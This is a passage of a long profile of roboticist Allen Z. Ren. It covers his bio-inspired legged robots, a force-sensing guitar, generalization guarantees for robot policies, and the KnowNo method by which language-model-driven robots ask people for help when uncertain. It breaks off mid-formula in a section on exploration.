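# Allen Z. Ren: training, doctoral research at Princeton and work at Physical Intelligence

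## Who is Allen Z. Ren, and what training came before the doctorate?

Allen Z. Ren is a roboticist who studies how robots learn to act and how far people can rely on them once they have learned. Ren is best known as lead author of KnowNo (2023), a method that lets a robot ask a person for help when it is uncertain about an instruction. Ren studied mechanical engineering and then robotics at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and started a doctorate at Princeton University in about 2019 under Anirudha Majumdar. During the doctorate Ren spent time at NVIDIA and, according to NVIDIA's profile of Ren, at Google DeepMind, the Toyota Research Institute and a Stanford robotics laboratory. In 2025 Ren joined Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots.

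Ren holds a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, with a minor in mathematics, and a master's in robotics, both from Johns Hopkins, according to Princeton University's *Jacobus Fellows* (2025). That announcement named Ren among the winners of the university's top honor for graduate students. Ren was then in the sixth year of the doctorate, and the starting date of 2019 is inferred from this.

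Ren's given name is Zhiyi, and the papers up to 2019 carry the name Zhiyi Ren. Ren writes on a personal website that "Allen" is for people who do not speak Chinese, who find Zhiyi very difficult to pronounce. The first paper signed Allen Z. Ren dates from 2020 and is also the first from Princeton. A paper on a force-sensing guitar went online under the old name in 2023, but Ren's publication list places it at a 2019 conference. Records from the summer of 2018 confirm that the two names belong to one person. Carnegie Mellon University lists "Allen Ren" as a visiting student from Johns Hopkins that summer, and the research poster from the visit has Zhiyi Ren as its first author.

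### Robots that run without looking

Ren's earliest published research came from Chen Li's laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which studies how animals and robots move over difficult ground. Mobile robots usually sense an obstacle and plan a way around it. This works less well at high speed, in rubble or on a forest floor, because sensor readings are noisy and there is little time to react. Li's group wanted to know how much the body itself could do to get past obstacles without any sensing.

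In *Dynamic traversal of large gaps by insects and legged robots reveals a template*, Gart, Yan and colleagues (2018) had seven cockroaches and one six-legged robot run at a gap in a track. Ren was fourth of five authors, and the paper's note on contributions credits him and Ratan Othayoth with developing the robot. Sean Gart designed the study, ran the experiments and worked out the theory. The robot was 25 cm long and weighed 194 g, with a laser-cut acrylic body, 3D-printed S-shaped legs wrapped in friction tape, and a rounded plastic shell in front to imitate a cockroach's shape. It ran at up to eight body lengths a second and had no sensors, so its motors drove the legs regardless of what was ahead.

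The robot always crossed gaps of up to 0.4 body lengths, and the cockroaches crossed them 93% of the time. Only two of the seven cockroaches ever crossed a gap of a full body length, and the robot never did at its top speed. The outcome depended on whether the head reached the far edge before dropping below it. When it didn't, both the cockroaches and the robot failed every time.

This led the group to a very small model, which they called a template. It treats the runner as a rigid body that tips downward about its rear end as the legs lose the ground. The angular acceleration is

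ω̇ = ξ · m · g · b · cos β / (2I), with I = m · b² / 3

where m is the mass, b the body length, g gravity, β the pitch angle, and ξ a factor that grows as more of the body passes the edge. Put the second expression into the first and the mass cancels. That is why one model can serve for a cockroach of under 3 g and a robot some seventy times heavier. Once the rear has left the edge too, the body falls freely. The longest gap it can bridge is then d = v₀ · t, the approach speed multiplied by the time the head takes to fall to ground level.

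The model tracked the measured limits well, even though Gart and colleagues fitted no parameters to the data. It also predicted that a robot should get farther if it pitches its nose upward at the edge. Changxin Yan built a weighted tail that did this with a quick swing, and the widest gap the robot could cross rose by half, to 1.2 body lengths. However, the model covers the crossing only until the head touches the far side. After reaching that point, the robot fell back into the gap 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the cockroaches, which could grip and pull.

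Ren led a smaller study from the same laboratory and presented it to the American Physical Society in 2018. In *Legged Robots Change Locomotor Modes To Traverse 3-D Obstacles With Varied Stiffness*, Ren, Othayoth Mullankandy and Li drove a cockroach-like robot into a row of grass-like beams whose stiffness they could set precisely. The robot ran straight over soft beams, rolled onto its side to slip between medium ones, and reared up before rolling when the beams were stiff. Crossing took 1.0 second with soft beams and 3.1 seconds with stiff ones. Nobody had programmed these responses. The group explained them by comparing the energy barrier that the beams created with the jolts of kinetic energy that the robot gained as its legs and body struck things.

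### A summer of stairs

In the summer of 2018, Ren worked with Aaron Johnson at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh on stair climbing with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that had to detect what it hit. Their starting point in *Toward Robust Stair Climbing of the Quadruped using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Ren and Johnson, 2018) was that most existing methods assumed regular, unobstructed stairs. Outdoor stairs are often irregular and obstructed.

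Ren and Johnson wanted their robot, Minitaur, to detect stairs through its legs. Two motors drive each leg directly, without a gearbox, so a knock on the foot almost immediately changes how the motors move. Telling a knock from ordinary error is difficult because a fast-moving leg lags behind its commanded position even in empty air. So they wrote an observer, a program that calculates how the leg should move if nothing is touching it, and compared that with the leg's actual motion. The mismatch was much smaller than the ordinary lag while the leg swung freely. It jumped when the leg hit a stair, which triggered the robot to start climbing.

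The first version ran offline, in simulation, because the robot's onboard computer was too weak for the full calculation. Its errors accumulated over a sequence of maneuvers. The replacement ran on the robot and kept no memory of earlier steps. To make it fast enough, they simplified the physics by treating the four links of each leg as separate masses. The climb was scripted. The robot trotted up to the stair, threw its front and rear legs upward in turn, recovered from slips by whirling its legs quickly, and trotted on the step to straighten itself.

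By the end of the summer, Minitaur could consistently detect the stair and obstacles on the ground from different starting distances. Detecting obstacles on the stairs was still in progress, as was robust climbing, the project's goal.

### The force-sensing guitar

The guitar is the most complete piece of engineering from these years. Guitarists, including experts, often injure their hands by pressing the strings too hard for years. WUSA9's *Playing through injury*, a television report on the project, said that 50 to 76% of professional musicians report muscle or joint injuries from playing, and credited the figure to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pressing too lightly makes a note sound bad, but pressing too hard doesn't, and the habit is hard to break.

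In *Multi-Contact Force-Sensing Guitar for Training and Therapy*, Ren, Hsu and colleagues (2023) set out to make the force of a guitarist's fingers visible. Ren is the first of seven authors, who include Serap Bastepe-Gray, a physician and musician at the university's Peabody Institute. An earlier experiment used two commercial force sensors mounted on a guitar. They changed the instrument's shape considerably and measured only the total force on the neck, not the force from each finger.

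The new design was a replacement fretboard 4 mm thick. Frets are the metal ridges across a guitar's neck, and a player chooses a note by pressing a string against one of them. The team cut the first twelve frets into separate pieces, one under each of the six strings, which gives 72 places to measure. Each piece is a flexure, a bit of aluminum shaped to bend slightly and spring back. It bends by 0.2 mm under 25 newtons, roughly the weight of 2.5 kg. A photointerrupter under each flexure shines infrared light at it and measures how much comes back. That amount changes as the flexure moves, and the electronics convert the change into a force reading. The system can measure differences as small as 0.1 newtons, which by the same proportion is a movement of less than a thousandth of a millimeter.

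The sensors use light because optical parts are cheap and tiny and avoid the problems of the alternatives. Pressure-sensitive materials tend to drift, and their readings depend partly on whether the force is rising or falling. Capacitive sensors need complicated circuits. Stray light from one optical sensor can reach its neighbor, so the aluminum case fills the space between frets to block light there, and the circuit switches the sensors on one after another so that two neighbors on the same fret are never lit together. The system reads the whole board 20 times a second, for 1,440 readings per second, and a screen shows the force at every crossing of string and fret. A tile turns red when the player presses harder than a set limit.

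To check the sensors, Ren and colleagues built a rig that pressed on each of the fretboard's 72 modules with a known force between 0 and 25 newtons. They aimed for an average error below 0.4 newtons, which the paper gives as the system's accuracy. Most of the modules (81%) met this target, but about fourteen did not. On 90% of the modules, the largest single error stayed under 1.25 newtons, or 5% of the full range. These errors hardly matter for a warning about a heavy grip, but they would matter more to someone studying a light touch.

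The team suspected that temperature differences across the board caused the variation. They had put an extra reference sensor at each fret to correct for it, but did not use the correction when musicians tried the guitar. In another compromise, the lowest seven frets are dummies that make room for the electronics. The sensors also register only downward force, so they miss the sideways pull of a vibrato.

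Musicians from the Peabody Institute said in a questionnaire that the display was helpful, though they noticed slight differences in the sound. Greg Hays, a classical guitar student there, told WUSA9 he was relieved to learn that he over-pressed only at particular points in each piece, so he didn't need to rebuild his whole technique. It would take a much longer study to find out whether players who practice with the display get hurt less often.

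### The question at Princeton

In all of these projects, the builders could check their work more or less directly. The guitar team pressed every one of the 72 sensors, and for the running robot, an equation predicted what would happen at a gap nobody had tried. Majumdar's group at Princeton, the Intelligent Robot Motion Laboratory, works on machines that cannot be checked in either way. Nobody can test a household robot in every kitchen, and if a neural network controls it, no short formula predicts how it will do in the next one. The laboratory's central question is how a robot trained in some places can be trusted in others.

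A policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses, such as a camera image, into its next action, such as an arm movement. Generalization is how well a policy works in places or with objects that were not in its training. Success in training is a poor measure of generalization because training adjusts the policy to the exact cases it trains on. A policy that picks up 95 of the 100 mugs it practiced on may do much worse with new mugs.

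There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy it. Princeton Engineering's *A small drone flies down a corridor while avoiding obstacles* (2020) describes an early case from the laboratory, in which a human "expert" guided a simulated robot through picking up objects and moving around obstacles. Ren, by then a graduate student, was the lead author and provided the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, with a score for how well each attempt went. No one has to show the robot what to do, but it may need an enormous number of attempts, and many of the early ones go badly.

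That is a strong reason to train in simulation, where a crash does no damage. But simulation creates a new problem, which researchers call the gap between simulation and reality, or "sim-to-real". Simulated objects slide and collide a little differently from real ones, and simulated camera images look too clean, so a policy that does well in the simulator can fail on the actual robot. The Gradient's *Bringing Learning to Robotics* (2018), a report from a robotics conference held the year before Ren came to Princeton, treated this transfer as the one major problem with an otherwise attractive approach. Ren later worked on it. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) added a middle stage, called "Lab", where a robot that navigates indoors by camera trains under more realistic and more safety-critical conditions before it enters a real building.

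Better training narrows these gaps but does not show how wide they still are, so Majumdar's group also wanted a numerical guarantee. Princeton Engineering describes this as a statement of how likely a policy is to perform reasonably well on cases it was not trained on, calculated before anyone relies on the robot where failure would have serious consequences.

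## What did the doctoral research try to guarantee about robots?

Majumdar's group wanted to guarantee a ceiling on a policy's average failure rate in new cases. They calculated it with a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct"), a theorem that limits, with a stated probability, how much worse a trained policy can do on new cases than on its training cases. Researchers had mostly applied such theorems to tasks like labeling images. Majumdar and a colleague, Goldstein, applied them to robot control in 2018, before Ren arrived. Ren's first Princeton paper, *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020), extended them to imitation learning. The team trained policies to lift mugs, push boxes across a table and steer a wheeled robot around furniture.

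### From demonstrations to a bound

For the mugs, Ren used a 3D computer mouse to steer a simulated arm through five good grips in each of 60 scenes. The 300 demonstrations took about an hour. A mug has many good places to grip, all around the rim, and a simple network performs badly with that variety. So the team used a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The first compresses each demonstration into ten numbers, and the second rebuilds the grip from those numbers and the camera image.

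Ren and colleagues then froze the second network. With that network fixed, each set of ten numbers defines a complete policy. For example, one set makes the arm grip the near side of the rim, and another makes it grip the far side. Drawing the numbers at random from ten bell curves gives a distribution over policies. Policies drawn from this starting distribution, called the "prior", lifted new simulated mugs 83.3% of the time.

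The team then tuned the distribution on 500 new simulated environments, each with its own mug in its own position. They drew sets of numbers from the distribution, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and scored them. They then adjusted the center and width of each bell curve to favor the draws that had worked. The tuned distribution, called the "posterior", produced grips that clustered around one spot on the rim instead of spreading along it.

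What the tuning tried to minimize was the bound itself:

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √R, with R = [KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N / δ)] / (2N)

C_D(P) is the average failure rate in new environments, which nobody can measure directly. C_S(P) is the average failure rate in the N training environments. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far tuning has moved the distribution P from its starting point P₀. δ is the chance that the inequality is false because the training environments were an unlucky sample.

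Suppose there are 500 environments, the divergence is 5, δ is 1% and the policy fails in 5% of training runs. The logarithm is then about 8.4, so R is (5 + 8.4) / 1,000 = 0.0134, and its square root is about 0.116. Adding the 5% gives a bound of roughly 17% failure, so a policy that succeeded in 95% of training runs gets a guarantee of only about 83%. With 2,000 environments and everything else the same, the bound drops to about 11%. A divergence of 5 is realistic, since the settings that Ren and colleagues published for the easier box-pushing policy give about 5.4.

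Demonstrations also help under this formula, because a good starting distribution needs less tuning, which keeps the divergence small. Variety in the starting distribution mattered too. In the furniture task, a distribution that included several routes reached 79.9% success after tuning, while one that always took the same gap reached 70.6%.

The team computed the final figures with a tighter version of the theorem, which would give about 12% in the example above. The mug results are based on 500 training environments and the others on 1,000. Each guarantee holds with 99% probability.

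| Task | Before tuning | Guaranteed success | After tuning, in simulation | Real robot, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting mugs | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easier | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, harder | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Driving around furniture | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | none |

The real arm had no extra training. It tried 25 mugs in each run and failed once, on a mug that was wider at the base than at the rim. It did less well at pushing boxes. Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* reported success rates of 93% on the easier task and 80% on the harder one, but the 93% was the best of three runs, and the other two fell below the guarantee. Over the three runs, the arm succeeded in 39 of 45 easier pushes, or 87%. That is so close to the guaranteed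 88.8% that 45 pushes are too few to tell whether the guarantee failed.

The guarantee didn't strictly apply to those pushes, because the theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, and the real boxes and table did not. The simulated boxes weighed between 100 and 200 g, while three of the fifteen real ones weighed 226 g or more. Ren and colleagues suspected imperfect camera images and small differences in how objects move. The mugs also fell outside the simulated weight range, but the arm still managed them.

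A second limit is that the bound is an average over many environments and many draws of the policy, so it doesn't guarantee how well the robot will perform with any particular mug or in any particular kitchen. Majumdar told Princeton University that the group's guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95%, and that for a drone in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough".

### When the new cases differ from the old

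Ren and Majumdar (2021) relaxed the same-distribution assumption in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, which appeared in a journal in 2022. Their method, DRAGEN, trains a policy against the worst case among many distributions close to the training one. They measured closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another.

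DRAGEN manufactures training objects that are hard for the current policy. One network compresses each object's shape into a few numbers, z, and can turn the numbers back into a shape. A second network predicts from z how badly the policy will do, a figure written C̃(z). Starting from a real training object z₀, the program changes the numbers to increase

C̃(z) − λ · d(z, z₀)

where d is the distance from the original object and λ sets the penalty for straying. A mug might come back with a smaller opening. The program adds the new objects to the training set, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle 30 times. Ren and Majumdar also limited how steeply the predicted cost could change with z, so that objects far apart in z would differ in ways that matter for grasping.

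In tests on a real robot arm with 40 household objects, three DRAGEN policies succeeded 97.5%, 97.5% and 95% of the time. Domain randomization, the usual approach of training on randomly assembled shapes, gave 90% in all three runs, and training without added objects gave 82.5% to 85%. DRAGEN's advantage over domain randomization was modest but consistent, at two or three objects per run.

In a simulated test, a pendulum had to swing itself upright using its camera's view of a marked backdrop. The DRAGEN policy scored 0.858 on the kind of backdrop it trained with, where 1 is as good as knowing the pendulum's exact position. Moving the mark closer to the center halved the score to 0.432, which was still better than the 0.359 that plain training scored on the same shifted backdrops. DRAGEN also provides much less certainty than the earlier work. Its worst-case bound applies to the failure that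 the second network predicts, which may differ from the failure that occurs.

Ren was third author of two other 2022 papers on guarantees. One was about predicting when a robot will fail, and the other was about combining real and generated data to get stronger bounds.

Another weak point was that a success rate counts a collision with a child and a missed parking spot as the same kind of failure. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) separated safety from performance and used the "Lab" stage between simulation and reality. Ren was joint first author with Kai-Chieh Hsu, an electrical engineer at Princeton. The robot has a performance policy that steers it toward the goal and a backup policy that keeps it away from obstacles. A safety critic estimates whether the next action would make a collision unavoidable. If it would, the backup policy takes over for that step.

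This safety critic uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory for working out which states inevitably lead to failure. It can learn from near misses, whereas earlier critics learned only from whether the robot had crashed. Hsu and colleagues recorded 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than earlier safe reinforcement learning methods, depending on the setting. The simulation stage supplies the prior and the Lab stage tunes it, and the result is a PAC-Bayes bound, as in the mug work. Building safety into the policies improved the bounds by 40% over previous work of this kind.

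The bounds guaranteed success rates of 70% to 90% in unseen environments. Hsu and colleagues then sent a four-legged robot through ten real indoor spaces, three times each, with only an ordinary color camera, a much harder test than a mug on a table. The paper names households with children as a place where a robot needs such a guarantee, but a 70% bound still allows the robot to fail in three runs out of ten.

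Neither project could do much about a simulator that was wrong. Ren worked on this problem with the Toyota Research Institute, which had helped fund DRAGEN. Hongkai Dai, one of his Toyota co-authors, had commented on the Princeton guarantees as an outside expert in 2020. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) began with tasks that no simulator reproduces properly, such as scooping up food with a spatula that bends against the table.

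The standard remedy is system identification, which means adjusting the simulator's friction, shapes and other settings until simulated motion matches real motion. AdaptSim instead looks for settings that produce a policy that works, even if they match reality less well. The first phase takes place entirely in simulation, with some simulated worlds standing in for the real one. A program learns by reinforcement learning how to change the settings based on how a policy performs in those worlds. At each step it raises or lowers each setting by a fixed amount, or leaves it alone, and it is scored on how well the resulting policy does the task. In the second phase, the trained program adjusts the settings using a handful of trials on the real robot.

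AdaptSim used 16 real trials for the task of pushing a heavy bottle to a target, while methods that trained or fine-tuned the policy directly on real pushes used 40 and performed about as well. In scooping slices of fake cucumber, which are thin and hard to get under, AdaptSim reached 60% success while the other methods failed. The 60% is a rough figure because the team averaged the scooping results over only five trials.

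AdaptSim treated the cucumber slice as an ellipsoid, although it is a thin cylinder. System identification modeled it as a cylinder, and the resulting policy could not scoop it up at all. The pendulum tests, where Ren and colleagues could measure everything, showed the same result more rigorously. In each of four target environments outside the simulator's range, system identification matched the motion better than AdaptSim but produced a worse policy, scoring 0.23 against 0.95 in one case. This is good evidence that realism is the wrong thing to optimize when the simulator can't match reality. AdaptSim has its own weak cases, including Brussels sprouts, and it provides no performance bound.

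### Telling a robot what a crowbar is for

By then Ren had already tried text as another source of information about unfamiliar objects. In *Leveraging Language for Accelerated Learning of Tool Manipulation*, Ren, Govil and colleagues (2022) asked whether a written description could help a robot learn to use a new tool faster. They called their method ATLA, and the paper was Ren's first to rely on large language models.

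The team collected 36 objects, 27 for training and 9 for testing. Most were ordinary tools, but the team also included a banana because its inner curve might help push things. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each object's shape and common uses, which the team combined into 800 short texts per tool. Google's smaller model BERT turned each text into a list of 768 numbers, and the policy received these along with the camera images. The texts described the tool in the robot's gripper but gave no instructions for using it in the task.

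Training used meta-learning, which means practicing on many tools so that the next one takes less practice. The program starts from the policy's current settings θ, practices with one tool to get new settings θ′, and then moves the settings only part of the way from θ to θ′: θ_new = θ + α(θ′ − θ), where α is a fraction. Repeating this over many tools produces settings from which the policy can learn any one tool quickly.

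Language descriptions helped the robot use most of the nine new tools across the four tasks (pushing, lifting, sweeping and hammering). They helped more in sweeping and hammering, which were harder. With six tools, including the crowbar and the trowel, the robot did better with descriptions in every task. Given the full description, the policy used the crowbar's hook to steer a cylinder. It adapted less well when told only that a crowbar is a long and thin bar. When the team deleted "handle" from the descriptions of a trowel, the robot lost its grip on the tool.

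Language did not help in pushing or lifting a wineglass, where every method scored poorly, or in sweeping with a paint roller. In hammering, the policy never learned to strike with the flat head of a faucet, even though the descriptions improved its score. Ren and colleagues attributed such failures partly to exploration, since a robot may have information about a tool's useful part but never try the right way to hold it. Combining language with meta-learning worked better than adding language to ordinary training, so text alone does not explain the gains.

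All of this took place in simulation. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics* described the project as teaching a robotic arm to use tools it had never seen, without mentioning that the arm was simulated. The researchers expected the approach to carry over to real robots but did not test this.

### The dissertation and the Jacobus Fellowship

Ren's dissertation is titled "Generalizable Robot Learning with Formal Assurances". "Formal assurances" fits the mug paper and Sim-to-Lab-to-Real better than AdaptSim or the tool study, which present experimental evidence but no theorem. According to Princeton University, the dissertation is about teaching robots to understand what people mean, adapt to new environments and tasks, and recognize when they don't know something and ask. The last of these is the subject of KnowNo.

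In 2025 Ren was the engineering winner of the Porter Ogden Jacobus Fellowship, which supports four Princeton doctoral students, one from each division of the university, in their final year. By then he had published 15 papers and had two more under review. He told the university that matching a robot's understanding to human preferences, and letting robots explore and improve by themselves, would make them "achieve very high reliability while building trust between the robots and humans". That is a long-term hope, and the highest guarantee in the mug, box and furniture tests was 93%, for lifting mugs in a simulator.

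Majumdar spoke of Ren's "insatiable curiosity" and said that Ren had initiated many of the collaborations with companies. Majumdar also said that Ren was not satisfied with "one little piece of the robotics puzzle" and wanted to see how everything fits together. The publication list supports this. Alongside papers on grasping and navigation, it includes FlowDrone (2023), on which Ren was second of seven authors. FlowDrone describes a drone that measures the wind with hot wires so that it can hold steady in gusts.

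## How did KnowNo come about, and what did it show?

KnowNo grew out of a talk that Andy Zeng of Google Brain gave in Princeton's robotics seminar on November 11, 2022. The talk was titled "Language as Robot Middleware", according to Princeton University's *Princeton Robotics Seminar* (2022). Zeng had come to favor ordinary language as a way to connect the parts of a robot's software, and he invited the audience to help with the "gaps" between language and control. The talk led to a 2023 internship for Ren at Google DeepMind, which Google formed that year by merging Brain with DeepMind.

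Ren's KnowNo project dealt with instructions that a robot might misunderstand. Some robots use a large language model as a planner, which chooses the robot's next step from a spoken or written instruction. These planners can assign high confidence to a wrong plan, and people's instructions are often ambiguous. Planners of the time either never asked for clarification or needed elaborate prompts to do so, and neither kind let the user set a target success rate.

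In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set out to achieve what they called "uncertainty alignment", which means reaching a success rate that the user chooses while asking for as little human help as possible. They named their method KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". Ren was the first of fourteen authors and Majumdar the last, and each listed both Princeton and Google DeepMind as affiliations. Anushri Dixit and Alexandra Bodrova were at Princeton, and the other ten, including Zeng, were at DeepMind.

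### How the robot decides whether to ask

Suppose a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. The planner receives the instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. It then prompts the planner for the correct option and records the probability the planner gives each letter from A to E.

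The letters matter because a language model scores a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one, whatever it means. When Ren and colleagues had the robot score whole sentences instead, it asked for help every time an instruction used a vague number, as in "put some blocks in the green bowl", compared with 79% of the time when it scored letters.

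Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a score of 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.10 to the other three options together. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, both bowls remain and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.85 and the metal one 0.10, only the plastic bowl would remain and the robot would go ahead without asking.

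The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labeled past cases to turn a model's confidence scores into a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. The team sampled 400 cases and labeled the correct option in each, which took about an hour and a half for tasks with a single step. Each case then gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The basic rule puts these scores in order and picks the k-th smallest, where

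k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

N is the number of cases, ε is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 cases and a 15% error target, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so k is 341. If the 341st smallest error score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling in the first 341 places, and whenever it does, the correct option is on the robot's list. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. With a poor model, the threshold is lower, the lists are longer and the robot asks more questions.

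That 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases the team might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give less. Ren and colleagues therefore applied a stricter adjustment, which gives a 99% probability that the set they drew meets the target. With 400 cases, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%, which moves the cutoff from the 341st score to the 357th.

In a task with several steps, the robot's early actions change what it faces later. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the step where the model gave the correct action the lowest probability. If that step clears the threshold, every other step does too, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time and the guarantee still covers the whole task.

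KnowNo also reverses the order of Ren's earlier work, which started with a trained policy and used PAC-Bayes bounds to calculate the success rate it could be relied on to reach. With KnowNo, the user chooses the success rate first, and human help makes up for what the robot can't achieve alone.

### Results with 2023 models

The team ran most of the tests with PaLM 2, a 2023 language model from Google. The main baseline used the same scores without calibration. It added options to the list, starting from the most probable, until their total probability passed a set level.

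In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions with vague names ("receptacle" for a bowl), numbers or positions ("next to the green bowl"). Across 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. The uncalibrated baseline missed the target by more as the instructions became more ambiguous. Asking the model to list the plausible options itself worked badly and completed only 35% of tasks when positions were vague.

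A real robot arm on a table sorted toy food onto two plates according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts. The model was given only some of these preferences. A second real robot, with wheels and an arm, worked in an office kitchen. Some of its instructions could be interpreted unsafely, and others took common sense to interpret. For example, a person mentioned an apple and a bottle of water, said "it is rotten" and asked the robot to dispose of it.

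To compare the methods fairly, Ren and colleagues adjusted the baseline in simulation until it chose correct plans as often as KnowNo did. They then compared how much help each method needed.

| Test and method | Success level set | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, uncalibrated | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
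| Sorting, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo asked for help less often in both tests, by 14 percentage points. The column of success levels is at least as important. In the sorting test, 76% of KnowNo's plans were correct when it was set to 75%. The uncalibrated method gave the same result at a setting of 58%, which users could have found only by experimenting. When the team set that method to 75%, it asked for help at 87% of steps.

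With KnowNo, the robot arm still asked for help at least once in 92% of the 50 sorting trials. The tests were deliberately full of ambiguity, so the rate doesn't predict how often a robot would interrupt someone at home.

The choice of model affected the number of questions far more than the success rate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a bias toward the last two letters on the list, whatever they stood for. On the kitchen tasks, run without the physical robot, it still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. Better models should ask less when the difficulty is in reasoning, such as working out which item is rotten, but reasoning can't reveal which of two drawers a person has in mind.

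Training a model for this purpose can also reduce the number of questions. Ren and colleagues had tried fine-tuning GPT-3 on their scenarios to strengthen the baselines, but the model overfitted even with thousands of examples. They hoped that someone would train a model to express its uncertainty better and then apply conformal prediction to it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) did something close to this by building conformal prediction into the fine-tuning. It produced shorter lists and fewer requests for help than its baselines.

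### Where the guarantee stops

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee covers the plan and not its physical execution. The robot's plans were correct 87% of the time and its movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which together give a completion rate of about 75%. In the sorting test, the gap between correct plans and completed tasks was small because the arm failed to pick up an item only once in 50 trials, helped by clear tape on toys that were hard to grip by suction. For users, though, the completion rate is what matters. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) later addressed ambiguous instructions and unreliable movements together.

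KnowNo also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly. The planner works from a text list of them, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the list is wrong. In the sorting test, the object detector had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty, so the team avoided putting such items in the same trial.

New cases must also resemble the 400 calibration cases. Ren and colleagues imagined a robot collecting calibration cases from its user at home, but in their experiments they drew both the new and calibration cases from the same lists of objects and instructions. A household with different objects and wording would need its own calibration.

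The guarantee is also an average, so the robot won't necessarily ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen case, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option and didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, but the paper gives this as an example of the model's bias toward that drawer.

Like the success rates in Ren's earlier work, KnowNo's success rate weights all errors equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as choosing the wrong soft drink. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* points out that a user could set a much lower error tolerance for a surgical robot than for one that cleans a living room. But a lower tolerance makes the robot ask more questions about everything, including harmless choices.

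KnowNo's proof and experiments both assume that the person answering the robot always picks the correct option when it is on the list. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In its study, eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated one as it learned three tasks, and stepped in when they thought it was failing. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People would probably do better at KnowNo's questions, because choosing between two bowls is much easier than steering an arm. But even a small error rate would lower the success rate below what the theorem gives.

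In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) made the quality of help part of how a robot decides whether to ask. Their robot explores tunnel-like spaces and learns from past missions when a person's help led to progress. It asks when it is unlikely to get further alone and help is likely to be useful. In simulation and with real users, this reduced unnecessary requests and supported novices without making experts perform worse. KnowNo asks whenever more than one option remains, without estimating whether help will be useful.

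A more basic challenge is that a robot's uncertainty may be the wrong signal for when to ask for help. In the Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), Michelle Zhao found that robot uncertainty and people's judgments of when to intervene agree only partly. If that holds for household tasks, a robot could meet KnowNo's definition of minimal help and still interrupt when its owner sees no need, or stay quiet when the owner would have stepped in. Zhao proposes also calibrating requests for help to people's preferences. The work is close to Ren's research, and Majumdar sat on Zhao's committee.

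### Looking again instead of asking

Ren began working on perception during a stay at ILIAD, the Stanford laboratory of Dorsa Sadigh, who also co-wrote the KnowNo paper. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) had a robot answer questions about a building it had never seen, such as whether the dishwasher in the kitchen was open. The robot drives around taking pictures until it is confident of the answer. It may answer wrongly if it stops too early, but exploring for too long wastes time.

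A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, replaces KnowNo's text list. Such models don't keep a map of where they have been, so the team built one outside the model. At each stop, the program marks up to three open spots on the camera image with letters, then asks the model which direction looks most useful for the question and whether any is worth exploring. The program adds the answers to the map as weights, and the robot favors unexplored areas with high weights.

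Conformal prediction decides when to stop. In each view, every possible answer y gets the score

Rel · (f(y) − 1)

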